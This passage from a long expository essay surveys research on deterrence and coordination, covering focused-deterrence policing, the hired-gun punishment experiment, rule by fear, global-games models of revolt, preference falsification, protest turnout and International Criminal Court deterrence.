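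This happened because the simulated people paid little attention to rare events, as real people often do when they learn from experience. Erev and colleagues cite an experiment by Barron and Erev in which most people preferred a 10 percent chance of losing 32 points to a certain loss of 3, although the gamble was slightly worse on average. Harsher punishment may therefore not make up for catching only a few offenders, even when the expected penalty is high enough in theory.

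### Warning offenders in practice

Police forces use a related approach called focused deterrence. They identify a small number of people or gangs who commit much of the serious crime in an area and tell them directly what will happen if they continue. The systematic review *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* compares these warnings to advertising, since people cannot respond to a threat they have not heard about. In Boston in the 1990s, the police told gangs that a killing by any member would lead to police action against the whole gang. This gave the other members a reason to restrain anyone who might start shooting. In High Point, North Carolina, the police built cases against local drug dealers, showed them the evidence and offered not to prosecute if they stopped dealing.

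The review covers 24 evaluations and finds a moderate reduction in crime on average. But none was a randomized experiment, and the effects were considerably smaller in studies that chose comparison areas or groups more carefully. Cities also tend to start such programmes when violence is unusually high and might have fallen anyway. Most programmes also offer help with jobs or drug treatment, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the threat.

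Kleiman's theory predicts that crime will stay low after most of the extra police have moved elsewhere, which is harder to test than whether crime falls in the first place. Even a real reduction in crime while the police were paying more attention would not show that an area had moved from one equilibrium to another, since ordinary deterrence would have the same effect. Focused deterrence also tends to start with the most violent offenders, who may be the hardest to deter. The police can still reduce crime by locking them up, but this uses capacity that, under the theory, good behaviour should free.

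Researchers have run randomized trials of HOPE, a probation programme from Hawaii that Kleiman cites as a promising application of his principles. A judge warned probationers that any violation, such as a failed drug test, would mean a short stay in jail almost immediately. In the original Hawaiian trial, people on the programme were much less likely to be arrested again than people on ordinary probation. But in 2016 Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported no overall reduction in new arrests in a trial with about 1,500 people in four other states. The Hawaiian result may have depended on the judge or on local conditions, and swift and certain punishment does not seem to be enough to reduce reoffending everywhere.

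### Hiring someone to punish the worst offender

The laboratory evidence is more encouraging. In the public-goods experiments described earlier, players paid to punish each other and often lost much of what they had gained from cooperating. *Gun for hire* (Andreoni and Gee, 2012) tested a "hired gun" who fines only the person who contributes least.

Their 192 participants played in groups of four, with new groups in every round. Each player had five tokens. A player earned $3 for each token kept, while each token put into the common project paid $2 to each of the four players. Four selfish players would contribute nothing and earn $16 each, but they could earn $41 each if they all contributed everything.

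The fine leaves the lowest contributor $3 worse off than the second-lowest. If the contributions are 5, 4, 4 and 1, the player who gave one token earned $9 more than the players who gave four, so pays a fine of $12. Players who tie for the lowest contribution are all fined, unless everyone contributed all five tokens.

Nobody wants to be the lowest contributor, so each player tries to give slightly more than whoever gives least. If all four give four tokens, each pays a $3 fine. A player who gives the fifth token loses only $1 and avoids the fine. In the only equilibrium, everyone contributes everything and nobody is fined. As with the numbered prisoners, the threat works because someone always has to be first in line for punishment, but here the players' behaviour determines the order. Andreoni and Gee compare this to a motorway where the police stop only the fastest car, so every driver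 wants to be at most the second fastest.

Participants played ten rounds under one set of rules and then ten under another. In some groups the hired gun was automatic, while in others the players had to raise $2 between them to hire it. The table shows averages per player in each round.

| Rules | Tokens contributed (out of 5) | Earnings after punishment costs |
|---|---|---|
| **First ten rounds:** no punishment | 1.56 | $23.82 |
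| **Next ten rounds:** automatic hired gun | 4.57 | $37.28 |
| Option to hire the gun | 4.16 | $35.44 |
| Players punish each other | 4.11 | $30.69 |
| **First ten rounds:** players punish each other | 2.09 | $22.36 |
| **Next ten rounds:** no change | 2.33 | $22.89 |
| Option to hire the gun as well | 3.67 | $31.87 |

Players who could only punish each other contributed about as much as those who could hire the gun, at least when both groups had started without punishment. But punishing each other cost $5.86 per player per round, compared with $1.35 for the hired gun. The hired gun cost more per dollar of fines, so the saving came from imposing fewer fines. Its advantage shrank over the last five rounds as the players who punished each other caught up.

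Paying for the gun could have led to second-order free-riding, since everyone benefits no matter who pays. But groups that had started without punishment hired it 85 percent of the time, and they usually paid more than they had to. Groups that could also punish each other hired it 72 percent of the time, and then spent much less on punishing each other. Hiring was cheap compared with the roughly $25 that each player could expect to gain in theory, and any two of the four players could pay for it. People may be less willing to pay for a punisher when it is more expensive or when more of them have to agree.

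The size of the advantage over peer punishment is uncertain. Andreoni and Gee were surprised that, in the last ten rounds, players who could only punish each other earned $30.69 if they had first played without punishment, but $22.89 if they had punished each other from the beginning. Each figure comes from only three sessions of 12 people. The exact fines also matter. A later experiment, *Firing the right bullets*, found that the hired gun was less effective without the penalty for being the only lowest contributor.

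The hired gun was also a computer program that had an exact record of everyone's contributions and always applied the rule. A human punisher might misjudge who had contributed least, spare friends or demand money from people who had done nothing wrong. Andreoni and Gee left abuse of power to later research and suggested that anyone given this job should have only limited authority.

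## How beliefs about other people decide who obeys

Unlike the automatic hired gun, a ruler needs people to carry out his punishments, and they may hate him as much as everyone else does. Whether they obey him can depend almost entirely on what they expect other people to do.

### A ruler with no loyal supporters

David Hume argued in an essay on government that nobody could rule by fear alone. One man can overpower only a few others, so a tyrant can frighten a country only if some people serve him for reasons other than fear. Kavka (1983), in *Rule by Fear*, showed how a tyrant could rule without such supporters. Every subject may hate him, but each obeys, and punishes others on command, because each expects the other subjects to do the same.

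Suppose the ruler orders a man to arrest his neighbour. The guilt and lost friendship from making the arrest would be a loss of 5 to the man. If he refuses, the ruler will order another subject to punish him, which would be a loss of 100. By the target's calculation from the first section, he should obey if there is more than a 5 percent chance that the other subject would obey. That subject faces the same choice, as does whoever would have to punish him for refusing. They all obey if they all expect obedience, but if they all expect refusal, they all refuse and the ruler can do nothing about it. Both outcomes are equilibria, even though the people hate the ruler equally in each.

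A ruler's threats work only if fear of punishment runs in a circle, so that even the highest rank fears someone. If soldiers feared only their officers, officers feared only the generals and the generals feared nobody, the generals could safely refuse orders. The officers would foresee this and refuse too, and then so would the soldiers. But if the generals believe that their own soldiers would arrest them on the ruler's orders, every rank has someone to fear, so no rank will start refusing.

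A ruler also makes second-order free-riding harder. A subject ordered by name to punish someone cannot leave the task to others, as the farmers with the irrigation channel could, because everyone can see who has refused. The ruler's main contribution may be to say who should punish whom, so that the subjects don't have to agree on it themselves.

Almost all real tyrants have some supporters, and even a few can make a big difference. Suppose one subject in ten is loyal and would carry out any order. A man who refuses to arrest his neighbour then runs at least a 10 percent risk of punishment, an expected loss of 10, whatever he expects the other nine-tenths to do. He therefore obeys, as does everyone else in his position. The loyal tenth could not control the country by themselves, but in this example their presence removes the equilibrium in which everybody refuses.

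The French writer Étienne de La Boétie raised the problem in an essay he probably wrote in 1552 or 1553, now published in English as *The Politics of Obedience* (2008). He told the subjects of a tyrant, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." He argued that they could bring the tyrant down without fighting because he has no eyes to spy with and no arms to strike with except those they lend him.

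La Boétie did not think fear could explain why people went on serving a ruler. He thought cowardice might lead a few people to submit to one man, but surely not a million. Kavka's account suggests that each of the million has good reason to be afraid, because each faces the ruler and 999,999 other people. La Boétie's advice to stop serving would work if everyone followed it, but someone who followed it alone would be arrested.

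In *Meditation on Obedience and Liberty*, written in the 1930s, Simone Weil complained that La Boétie had asked why so many people obey one ruler but had not answered the question. She thought large numbers were a weakness, because rulers are few enough to act as a single body, while their subjects are only "one plus one plus one, and so on". She did not believe organizing the masses could change this, because only a limited number of people can be closely united.

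### Law as a shared expectation

The economist Kaushik Basu applied similar reasoning to ordinary law in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). A new law does not change what police officers and judges are able to do. Economists often treat a ban on speeding as a change in payoffs, since drivers who speed will now be fined, but this assumes that the police will choose to stop those drivers and that judges will choose to make them pay.

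In Basu's view, a law works by changing what people expect of each other. A driver slows down because he expects an officer to stop him if he doesn't. The officer would stop him because she expects trouble from her superiors if she lets him go, and they have similar reasons to discipline her. The law makes one of the available equilibria stand out as what game theorists call a focal point, so everyone expects everyone else to follow it. If drivers and police all expect each other to ignore a law, it has no effect, as happens with many laws that parliaments have neglected to repeal.

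Law can restrain rulers in the same way. Suppose a constitution limits a president to two terms, and he keeps giving orders after his second ends. An official who refuses alone will probably lose her job, but if she expects her colleagues to refuse as well, she has little to fear from him. The term limit gives all the officials the same date to stop obeying, so each has a reason to expect the others to refuse.

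If Basu is right, any behaviour that a law produces could in principle have come about without it. The main objection is that some people want to follow the law because it is the law. An officer who considers it her duty to enforce whatever parliament passes gains a reason to stop speeding drivers once speeding is banned, so the ban changes her payoffs. Like the ruler's loyal tenth, a few such officers could give the rest a reason to enforce the law too.

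Basu could reply that the officer's sense of duty was part of the game all along, and that parliament only triggered it. This would save his claim but make it less informative, since almost any effect of a law would then fit. He also needs to explain why people treat one parliament's words as a focal point and ignore those of a rival government in exile. His theory is better at describing how an accepted authority can change behaviour than at explaining how it came to be accepted.

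### How weak a regime must be before it falls

Kavka and Basu both describe situations with several equilibria, but neither gives a rule for predicting which one people will reach. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found such a rule in 1993 by making the players slightly unsure about the game they were in. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin developed the idea in 1998 to explain attacks on currencies. In these models, which economists call global games, each player has a private and slightly inaccurate estimate of some fact that affects everyone's payoffs.

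Suppose a revolt succeeds if the share of the population that joins is at least θ, which measures the regime's strength. A regime with θ = 0.3 falls if at least 30 percent of the people revolt. Anyone who joins a successful revolt gains b, anyone who joins a failed one loses c, and anyone who stays home gets 0.

If the regime's strength, θ, is zero or less, the regime will fall even if nobody revolts. If θ is above 1, it will survive even if everybody does. In between, if everyone knows θ exactly, there are two equilibria, one in which everybody revolts and one in which nobody does. Heinemann, in *Speculative Attacks and the Theory of Global Games*, describes the same three ranges for traders deciding whether to sell a currency. A central bank in the middle range will devalue if enough traders expect it to, and will hold the exchange rate otherwise.

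Now suppose that each citizen has only a private estimate of θ, a little too high or too low, and joins if the estimate is below some cutoff. A woman whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff knows that people with lower estimates will join and people with higher ones will not. But she has no idea how her estimate ranks in the country, so to her the share of people who will join is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Morris and Shin call such beliefs Laplacian, after the mathematician Laplace.

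The chance that at least a share θ will join is then 1 − θ, and the chance that the revolt will fail is θ. At the cutoff, she must be indifferent between joining and staying at home, so

b(1 − θ) = cθ, which gives θ = b/(b + c).

The revolt succeeds if θ is below this value and fails if it is above. The formula assumes that people had no particular expectation about θ before they estimated it.

If a person gains 1 by joining a successful revolt and loses 4 by joining a failed one, the critical value is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. The regime falls only if a fifth of the population or less is enough to overthrow it. If it takes a third, the regime survives, even if everyone would be better off revolting together.

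The private estimates rule out every other equilibrium. Someone whose estimate is clearly below zero will join whatever the others do. Someone with an estimate just above zero can expect those people to join, so they join too, and the same reasoning applies to slightly higher estimates, up to 0.2. A citizen with an estimate of 0.25 would have a 75 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 25 percent chance of losing 4, an average loss of 0.25, even if everyone with a lower estimate joined. Similarly, people who are sure θ is above 1 stay home, which gives those with slightly lower estimates a reason to stay home too, and so on down to 0.2. The prisoners whom the guard had numbered reasoned from one to the next in much the same way.

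The citizen's decision depends on her being unsure about the crowd as a whole. Under the uniform-belief rule, if the regime has a θ of 0.4, she sees a 40 percent chance that the revolt will fail. She would lose 1 on average by joining, so she stays at home. If she instead thought that each of the others would toss a coin, she would expect almost exactly half of a large population to join, and the same regime would seem certain to fall.

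### Why harsher punishment deters people who expect to escape it

If the regime raises the penalty for joining a failed revolt from 4 to 9, the critical value drops from 0.2 to 0.1. A regime with a θ of 0.15, which would have fallen before, now survives.

Greater fear of the punishment does not fully explain this. If the estimates are very accurate, nearly everyone knew under the old punishments that the revolt would succeed. A citizen who was 99 percent sure of success would still expect to gain 0.9 under the harsher penalty (0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 9), so she would keep joining if she expected the others to behave as before.

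But people with estimates just below 0.2 were close to indifferent, so a one-in-five risk of losing 9 keeps them at home. People with slightly lower estimates were relying on them, so they stay at home too, and so on down to 0.1. The citizen who was 99 percent sure of success is now almost sure of failure, because she expects nearly everyone else to stay away. The regime survives by changing what its subjects expect of one another, and it may never have to punish anybody.

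In the model, everyone who joins a failed revolt loses c, no matter how many people join. This is a strong assumption, because a regime that cannot punish everyone is less frightening to a large crowd than to a small one. A vow by the rebels to punish those who stay at home has the opposite effect from the regime's threat. It raises the critical value, as does anything else that makes joining a successful revolt more attractive.

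### News that everybody hears

The argument depends on people having private estimates. Suppose instead that an accurate newspaper report makes it common knowledge that θ is 0.4. Everyone now has the same estimate, so the woman at the cutoff no longer has to wonder how hers compares with other people's. Everybody joining and nobody joining are then both equilibria again.

People usually have both private and public information. *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2001) explains that the model gives a single answer only if the private information is accurate enough compared with the public information. In the standard version, where the errors follow a bell curve, the typical private error can be at most about 2.5 times the square of the typical public error. If public reports are typically wrong by 0.1, private estimates can typically be wrong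 by at most 0.025, so they must be at least four times as accurate. If the public error falls to 0.05, they must be at least eight times as accurate. Better public information therefore makes self-fulfilling revolts harder to rule out.

A regime has a reason to ban an article about the army's low morale even if everyone privately knows about it already, because publishing the article would make it common knowledge. A regime may also want to hold a huge military parade, where each spectator learns something about the army and sees that many others are watching the same thing.

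### Hidden opinions and sudden revolts

People who are afraid to disobey are usually also afraid to say what they think. They publicly express preferences they do not have because of what would happen if they told the truth, which the economist Timur Kuran called preference falsification. Their neighbours see what looks like support for the regime and hide their own opinions too. Even the ruler cannot tell how many people really support him, and it gets harder for him to find out as people fear him more.

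In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. He supposed that each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must openly oppose the regime before that person will do so too. An example like his has ten people with these thresholds, in percent:

0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. That is 10 percent of the population, too few for anyone else to join, so the country looks calm. If one of the people with a threshold of 20 then has a bad experience with the police and their threshold falls to 10, they join the protest and bring it to 20 percent. This is enough for the next person, whose arrival brings in the one after that, and soon nine of the ten are protesting.

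If the third person's threshold had been 30 instead of 20, the same bad experience would have produced a protest of only two people. Nobody could have told the two countries apart beforehand, because people do not reveal their thresholds and may not know them. Kuran cites a survey taken a few months after the Berlin Wall came down, in which 76 percent of East Germans said the revolution had completely surprised them and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

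In Kuran's account, citizens watch each other, so each protester is a public signal, and a small event that everyone sees can set off a much larger one. In the global-games model, everyone decides at once from private estimates. Weil had described moments like Kuran's, when the masses suddenly act as one and nothing can resist them, as she had seen in France in June 1936. She thought they could not last, because people have to go back to work, and the crowd then breaks up into individuals again.

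Kuran's theory is hard to test, and the revolutions were hard to predict, because people's thresholds are hard to observe beforehand. The theory can fit either outcome, since one can infer afterward that the thresholds were close together if a revolt happened or had a gap if it didn't. The survey supports his claim that revolutions surprise people, but other theories could also explain the surprise. Researchers have also mostly studied movements after they succeeded, when people may misremember what they once expected of others. Experiments can avoid both problems by measuring or controlling what people believe before they act.

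### Testing the cutoffs

*The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which compared people who shared the same information with people who had private estimates. The details below come from the longer working paper.

In an experiment in Frankfurt and Barcelona, 345 students played in groups of 15. In each situation, they chose between a safe option, which paid a fixed amount, and a risky one. The computer drew a number between 10 and 90, and the risky option paid that number of points if enough people chose it and nothing otherwise. When the number was higher, fewer people had to choose the risky option for it to pay. In most sessions, it took 10 of the 15 when the number was 40, but only 5 when it was 60. In some sessions everyone saw the number, while in others each player saw a private estimate that could be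 wrong by up to 10 in either direction.

A high number therefore represents a weak regime, and the safe payment is what a player gives up by joining an attack that fails. The table shows the number above which the risky option succeeded, averaged across the sessions with these hurdles and inexperienced players.

| | Safe option pays 20 | Safe option pays 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction if everyone takes the risk whenever success would pay more | 20 | 50 |
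| Prediction from the uniform-belief rule | 44 | 64 |
| Observed when everyone saw the number | 40.5 | 52.8 |
| Observed with private estimates | 44.2 | 54.7 |
| Prediction if people take the risk only when they need nobody else | 76 | 76 |

The uniform-belief rule predicted players' choices well when the safe option paid 20, but badly when it paid 50, because players were then much bolder than predicted. They did become more cautious when they had more to lose, as the rule predicts, but the cutoff rose by only 11 or 12 points instead of the predicted 20.

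Heinemann and colleagues found that public information did not make behaviour erratic, although in theory it allows many equilibria. Cutoffs varied about as much between groups with public information as between groups with private estimates. Within a group, players with public information coordinated better. They were also somewhat more willing to attack, with cutoffs about 2.5 points lower, which made a successful attack roughly 3 percentage points more likely.

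The players probably did not make their choices through the long chain of reasoning in the theory. Heinemann and colleagues cite other experiments in which people rarely reasoned through more than three levels of beliefs about beliefs. The choices of those who saw the number fit the simpler idea that each player thought every other player had about a two-in-three chance of taking the risk, though the experimenters arrived at that figure after seeing the results. No group settled on a cutoff that needed more than 12 of its 15 members, so people may be reluctant to rely on nearly everyone even when the stakes are a few euros. Someone who might go to prison if too few others joined would presumably be more cautious.

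### A leader who picks on one person at a time

The students in that experiment all faced the same choice, but a ruler can treat people differently. Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui studied this in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007). A leader decides whether to take money from one or both of two other players, who then decide whether to resist. Resistance costs something and works only if both resist. A selfish player whom the leader left alone therefore has no reason to help the victim, so the leader can safely take from one of them.

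When the two players could not communicate, leaders left both of them alone only 7 percent of the time. When the players could tell each other whether they intended to resist, this rose to between 25 and 37 percent, depending on whether they exchanged messages before or after the leader's decision. The messages were not binding, and purely selfish players would have had no reason to act on them. Some players were apparently willing to give up money to help a victim if they expected the victim to resist too, much like the people who preferred to punish only when somebody else did.

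When leaders could read the players' messages, the messages were different, and leaders used them to choose their victims. A ruler who listens in on his opponents can therefore use their conversations against them, even though talking would otherwise have helped them. Most leaders in the experiment still took money from somebody even when players could communicate.

### When other people's courage makes one stay at home

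All these models assume that people are more willing to resist if they expect others to. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in Hong Kong, where opponents of the Chinese Communist Party's influence marched every year on 1 July.

A week before the 2016 march, researchers asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to go and how many other students they thought would. About 17 percent said they would or probably would. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure. These students then expected a bigger turnout if they had guessed too low and a smaller one if they had guessed too high. Two weeks after the march, 1,234 students reported whether they had gone.

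| | Students who had guessed too low | Students who had guessed too high |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the information on expected turnout among fellow students | +4.5 points | −9.5 points |
| Marched without receiving the information | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Marched after receiving it | 1.4% | 7.3% |

Contrary to what the revolt model assumes, students were less likely to march when they learned that more of the others planned to, and more likely when they learned that fewer did.

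The result rests on only 37 marchers, 3 percent of the students, and just one of them had guessed too high and received no information. The effect on those who had guessed too low is also statistically weak. But the two groups moved in opposite directions, as expected if people respond to expected turnout in this way. If the students had wanted to please the researchers, or had taken a high figure as a sign that the march was worthwhile, they would have reacted the other way. Earlier studies had found that mobile phones and social networks increased protest in Africa and Russia, but these also tell people where and when to meet, so those studies could not isolate the effect of expected turnout.

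Cantoni and colleagues suggest several reasons for their result. Many students may have mainly wanted the march to be large enough to pressure the government. If it would be large enough without them, they could stay home and still benefit, like the farmers who left the patrol to others. In the revolt model, only those who join a successful revolt gain b, so nobody can get it by staying home. The students also thought that a bigger march was more likely to succeed but more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. Finally, marching in a small crowd reveals more about a person's convictions than marching in a large one. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be low tended to have friends with more extreme political views.

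If people react this way, news of widespread opposition cannot set off the kind of chain reaction Kuran described, since some people will stay home when they hear that others are going to protest. But a regime also cannot protect itself by persuading everyone that they are alone, because that belief will lead some of them to protest.

Cantoni and colleagues do not think this holds for every protest. The Hong Kong march was one event in a long campaign, under a government that still protected basic rights of assembly. A student who stayed at home in 2016 risked no punishment and could expect another march the following July. Cantoni and colleagues expect people to be more willing to join a large crowd when a single protest will end in either the fall of a dictator or the destruction of the movement. Kavka's subjects are much closer to that situation, because anyone who refuses an order alone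 can expect the others to punish him.

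## Punishers who gain power only later

Kavka's ruler already holds power when he gives his orders. A threat can also come from people who have no power yet, such as an exiled prince or a revolutionary party, or from people who are not yet born. These future punishers can discipline people now only under strict conditions, which are easiest to see in a game economists use to study pensions.

### Parents, children and pensions

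*Charity* (Hammond, 1975) showed that selfish people could have reason to support the old even if nobody forced them to. Suppose each person earns 10 units of food when young and nothing when old, and food spoils, so nobody can save. A person's satisfaction in each period is the square root of what they eat. Someone who keeps everything gets a lifetime total of √10, or about 3.16. Someone who gives 4 units to the old and later receives 4 from the young gets √6 + √4, or about 4.45.

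The old cannot repay the young, so a selfish young person will give only if people who are not yet born will later reward the gift or punish its absence. Those people can punish by withholding their own gift, and they gain by it because they eat 10 units instead of 6. They do not have to announce a threat, as long as the young expect them to do this.

A young person who withholds food as a punishment has to consider how the next generation will react. There are several possible rules:

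- **Nobody gives again after anyone has failed to give.** This is grim trigger, and it is credible because people who expect nothing in old age have no reason to give. But a single selfish person ends the pensions forever.
- **Each generation treats the old as the old treated their own parents.** Someone who punished selfish parents would then get no food in old age, for a total of 3.16. Feeding the selfish parents would bring 4.45, so the young would not punish them.
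- **People withhold food from the selfish, but support anyone who withheld it for that reason.** A punisher then gets √10 + √4, or 5.16, and is better off than if their parents had behaved well.

The third rule makes punishment credible and lets pensions recover after someone has been selfish. It also gives every generation a motive to accuse its parents of selfishness, so it works only if people can find out what really happened.

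### What the unborn need in order to punish

The chain of generations must have no known end. If everyone knew which generation would be the last, its members would have no reason to give. The generation before it would then have no reason to give either, and so on back to the first, as in the chain-store game. Uncertainty about the end can prevent this. In the example, giving 4 is worthwhile as long as the chance that another generation will follow is always above about 36 percent.

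Later generations must also know about past conduct. A son who sees only that his father gave nothing cannot tell whether the father was selfish or was punishing a selfish grandfather. To find out, he has to know how the grandfather behaved, which may depend on the great-grandfather.

*Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (Bhaskar, 1998) found that even mild limits on such knowledge rule out pensions when people don't randomize their choices. Pensions can survive if people randomize between giving and keeping, but they do so only when both choices are equally good for them. With small random differences in what people want, the choices are no longer equally good, and the only remaining outcome is that nobody gives.

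Finally, the target must still be alive and have something to lose. A man who expects to die before his children earn anything has no reason to fear that they will withhold his pension. Threats of punishment after his death can affect him only if he cares about something that will outlast him, such as his family or his reputation.

Organizations make these conditions easier to meet because new members join before older ones leave. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, argued that an organization without a fixed end can sustain cooperation even though every member eventually leaves. He found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. This makes sense if the reward for hard work is an easier job later, since a worker about to retire has no later job to lose.

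*Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (Kandori, 1992) extended the folk theorem to groups whose members are gradually replaced. Almost any mutually beneficial arrangement can last in such a group if members live and overlap for long enough. The person who punishes therefore doesn't have to be the one who made the threat. A party in exile could keep a list of its enemies and leave the punishment to future members.

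### Students in a line

In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (1998), Offerman, Potters and Verbon tested the pension game with 77 students at Tilburg University. Students chose in turn whether to cooperate, and each could see all the earlier choices. After each choice, there was a 90 percent chance that another student would join the line. The table shows what a student in the middle of the line earned, in Dutch guilders.

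| | Next student cooperates | Next student does not |
|---|---|---|
| Student cooperates | 50 | 15 |
| Student does not | 70 | 30 |

If the next student is sure to punish a failure to cooperate, cooperating is worthwhile when it has more than a 43 percent chance of being rewarded. But the students cooperated in only 5 of their 31 choices.

The researchers gave another group an earlier participant's advice to cooperate if everyone before them had cooperated, and otherwise not to. In this group, 11 of 30 choices were cooperative. Each group contained only four lines of students, so the difference could be due to chance.

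The threat was still too weak to make cooperation the more profitable choice. Students who received the advice cooperated 60 percent of the time after a cooperative choice, but also 29 percent of the time after an uncooperative one. Cooperators in this group earned 36 guilders on average, while the others earned 42.50.

The students also wrote down complete plans for the game. Of the 38 who received the advice, 20 wrote plans that punished earlier failures in some way, compared with 2 of the 39 who did not receive it. Another 16 of those who received the advice planned never to cooperate. The published version, *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001), is bleaker and reports that most students ignored the past even after receiving the advice.

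Offerman and colleagues then used a computer to combine the plans in random order. With plans from students who had received the advice, cooperation started at 37 percent but soon fell to 7 percent, below the 18 percent among students without advice. It fell lower because one stubborn student could set off a long chain of punishments. Replacing the recommended plan with one that spared people who had punished for good reason raised average cooperation to 23 percent.

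Some students also seemed reluctant to punish. In five cases, a student who had adopted the recommended plan cooperated in the live game when the plan called for punishment. The experiment suggests that people will not fear punishment by their successors just because such punishment would be an equilibrium. It does not show that pensions are fragile, because real families have affection and real pension schemes have laws.

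Overlapping membership may not help much either. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared groups that replaced one member at a time with groups that replaced both members at once. Newcomers who joined an existing member responded to what had happened before they arrived, but the experiment found at best weak evidence that replacing one member at a time increased cooperation.

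### Help us now or answer for it when we win

Children will have power over their parents whether or not the parents want them to, but the people a revolutionary movement threatens help decide whether it ever gains power.

Suppose a movement tells ten people to help it now or be punished when it wins. Helping lowers a person's payoff by 1, and the movement wins if at least six people help. If it wins, it punishes each person who refused with probability q, which lowers that person's payoff by 5. Apart from the risk of punishment, none of the ten cares who wins.

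| How many of the other nine help | Loss from helping | Expected loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 1 | 5q |

If exactly five others help, the tenth person's choice decides whether the movement wins. But this person has no reason to help, because refusing keeps the movement out of power and so prevents the punishment. The threat matters only if the movement would win anyway. If r is the chance that at least six others will help, helping pays only if

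5qr > 1.

Everyone refusing is an equilibrium. Nobody expects the movement to win, so r is zero and a person who helped would lose 1 for nothing. Everyone helping is also an equilibrium if q is above one fifth, because a person who refused alone would expect to lose more than 1. Everyone prefers the first equilibrium, in which they lose nothing. In the second, the movement has nobody to punish, but each person loses 1 to bring to power a movement that none of them wanted.

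The next table shows how confident a person must be that the movement will succeed before helping is in their interest. The last column assumes that the other nine decide independently.

| Chance that the movement punishes a refuser after winning (q) | Chance of at least six other helpers needed (r) | Chance that each of the others helps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | about 47% |
| 50% | 40% | about 57% |
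| 25% | 80% | about 73% |
| 20% or less | Helping never pays | – |

A harsher threat lowers these thresholds but has no effect on people who are sure the movement will lose. A person who considers every number of other helpers from zero to nine equally likely, as the citizen at the cutoff did in the global-games model, puts r at 40 percent. If q is one half and people see only a 5 percent chance of at least six other helpers, the harm would have to exceed 40 instead of 5. The movement may therefore gain more by exaggerating its support than by making its threats more frightening.

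### Refusing together

An agreement to refuse would be easy to keep, unlike an agreement to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, because nobody gains by helping a movement that is going to lose. Even if all ten were about to help, any five could stop the movement by refusing together, and each would save 1. If only four refused, the movement would still win with six helpers, and each of the four would risk punishment.

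The ten also do better if they decide one at a time and in full view. Suppose five have already helped and only one person is left. That person refuses, because helping would put the movement in power and leave the helper worse off by 1. The person before foresees this and also refuses, as does everyone earlier in the line. Since nobody will be the sixth helper, nobody has a reason to be the first.

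This reasoning relies on people trusting those who come after them. If five people have helped and q is one half, the next person should refuse only if there is less than a 40 percent chance that someone later will help. The movement can exploit such doubts by collecting pledges in secret and hiding the true number.

If six of the ten are sincere supporters who would help without any threat, the movement is sure to win, and the other four should help whenever q is above one fifth. If only five are sincere, the other five can still keep the movement out of power by all refusing. The threat is therefore most convincing when the movement has enough sincere supporters to win without it.

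The government in power can also threaten helpers. Suppose that if the movement fails, the government harms each helper by 5 with probability one half, and that q is also one half. Someone who expects the other nine either all to help or all to refuse is then better off helping only if the chance that they all help is above 70 percent. Without the government's threat, that chance would only have to be above 40 percent.

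### Whether the winners would punish

So far q has been a given number, but the movement will decide whether to punish only after it has won. This is Selten's problem again, except that the movement lacks even the chain store's reason to punish, which was to deter competitors in the next town. Punishing also takes police and prisons, and it may turn people against a new government that needs their cooperation.

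A new government might still have reasons to follow through on its threats. It may want to take its opponents' property, or its supporters may demand revenge. It may also expect to need help again, such as against a foreign invasion, and want people to remember what happened to those who refused last time. This last reason doesn't apply to a movement that won't need help after it wins.

The movement's capacity to punish matters too. In the game, a winning movement has at most four refusers to punish. In a country of 10 million adults, a movement might win with 100,000 helpers and then be able to prosecute 50,000 people. If it chose them at random from the 9.9 million who had not helped, each would have about a one-in-200 chance of punishment. For the threat to persuade even someone who was sure the movement would win, the punishment would have to be about 200 times as bad for them as helping.

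People must also believe that helping will protect them. If the movement would harm 50 percent of those who refused and 35 percent of those who helped, helping would reduce a person's expected loss by only 0.75, less than its cost of 1. When movements later turn on their own supporters, as the Soviet Communists did under Stalin with many of the old Bolsheviks, other people find it harder to believe that helping will protect them.

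### A court that has to wait for an arrest

It is hard to measure how people respond to a movement's threats, because people who help may be afraid, sincere or both. The evidence is better for the International Criminal Court, which faces a similar problem. The court can try people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but it has no police and depends on states to make arrests. A president who orders massacres usually controls his country's police, so the court may get hold of him only after he has lost power, and only if another government is willing to hand him over.

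Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, looked for evidence that the court's threat works anyway. They counted the civilians whom governments and rebels intentionally killed between 1989 and 2011 in 101 countries that had experienced civil war since 1945. Governments that had joined the court killed about 47% fewer civilians than otherwise similar governments that had not. Governments also killed fewer civilians when the court's prosecutors had recently been more active.

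These reductions are surprisingly large for a court that had convicted almost nobody by 2011. Jo and Simmons think fear of trial is only part of the explanation. A leader the court accuses may also lose foreign aid or support at home. They found that joining the court was associated with a larger drop in killings in countries that received more aid or had a growing number of human rights organizations. Donors and citizens who already have power impose these other penalties, and the court helps them agree on what to punish.

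The governments that joined may also have been planning to reform already. To account for this, Jo and Simmons controlled for differences between countries and compared similar ones, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out unobserved differences. The evidence on rebels is weaker. Jo and Simmons (2017) published a correction under the same title after a coding error was found. The corrected results still suggest that rebels killed fewer civilians when prosecutors were more active, though only with marginal statistical significance. They also show that rebels killed more civilians in countries that had joined the court, roughly 70 percent more in the simplest version of the analysis.

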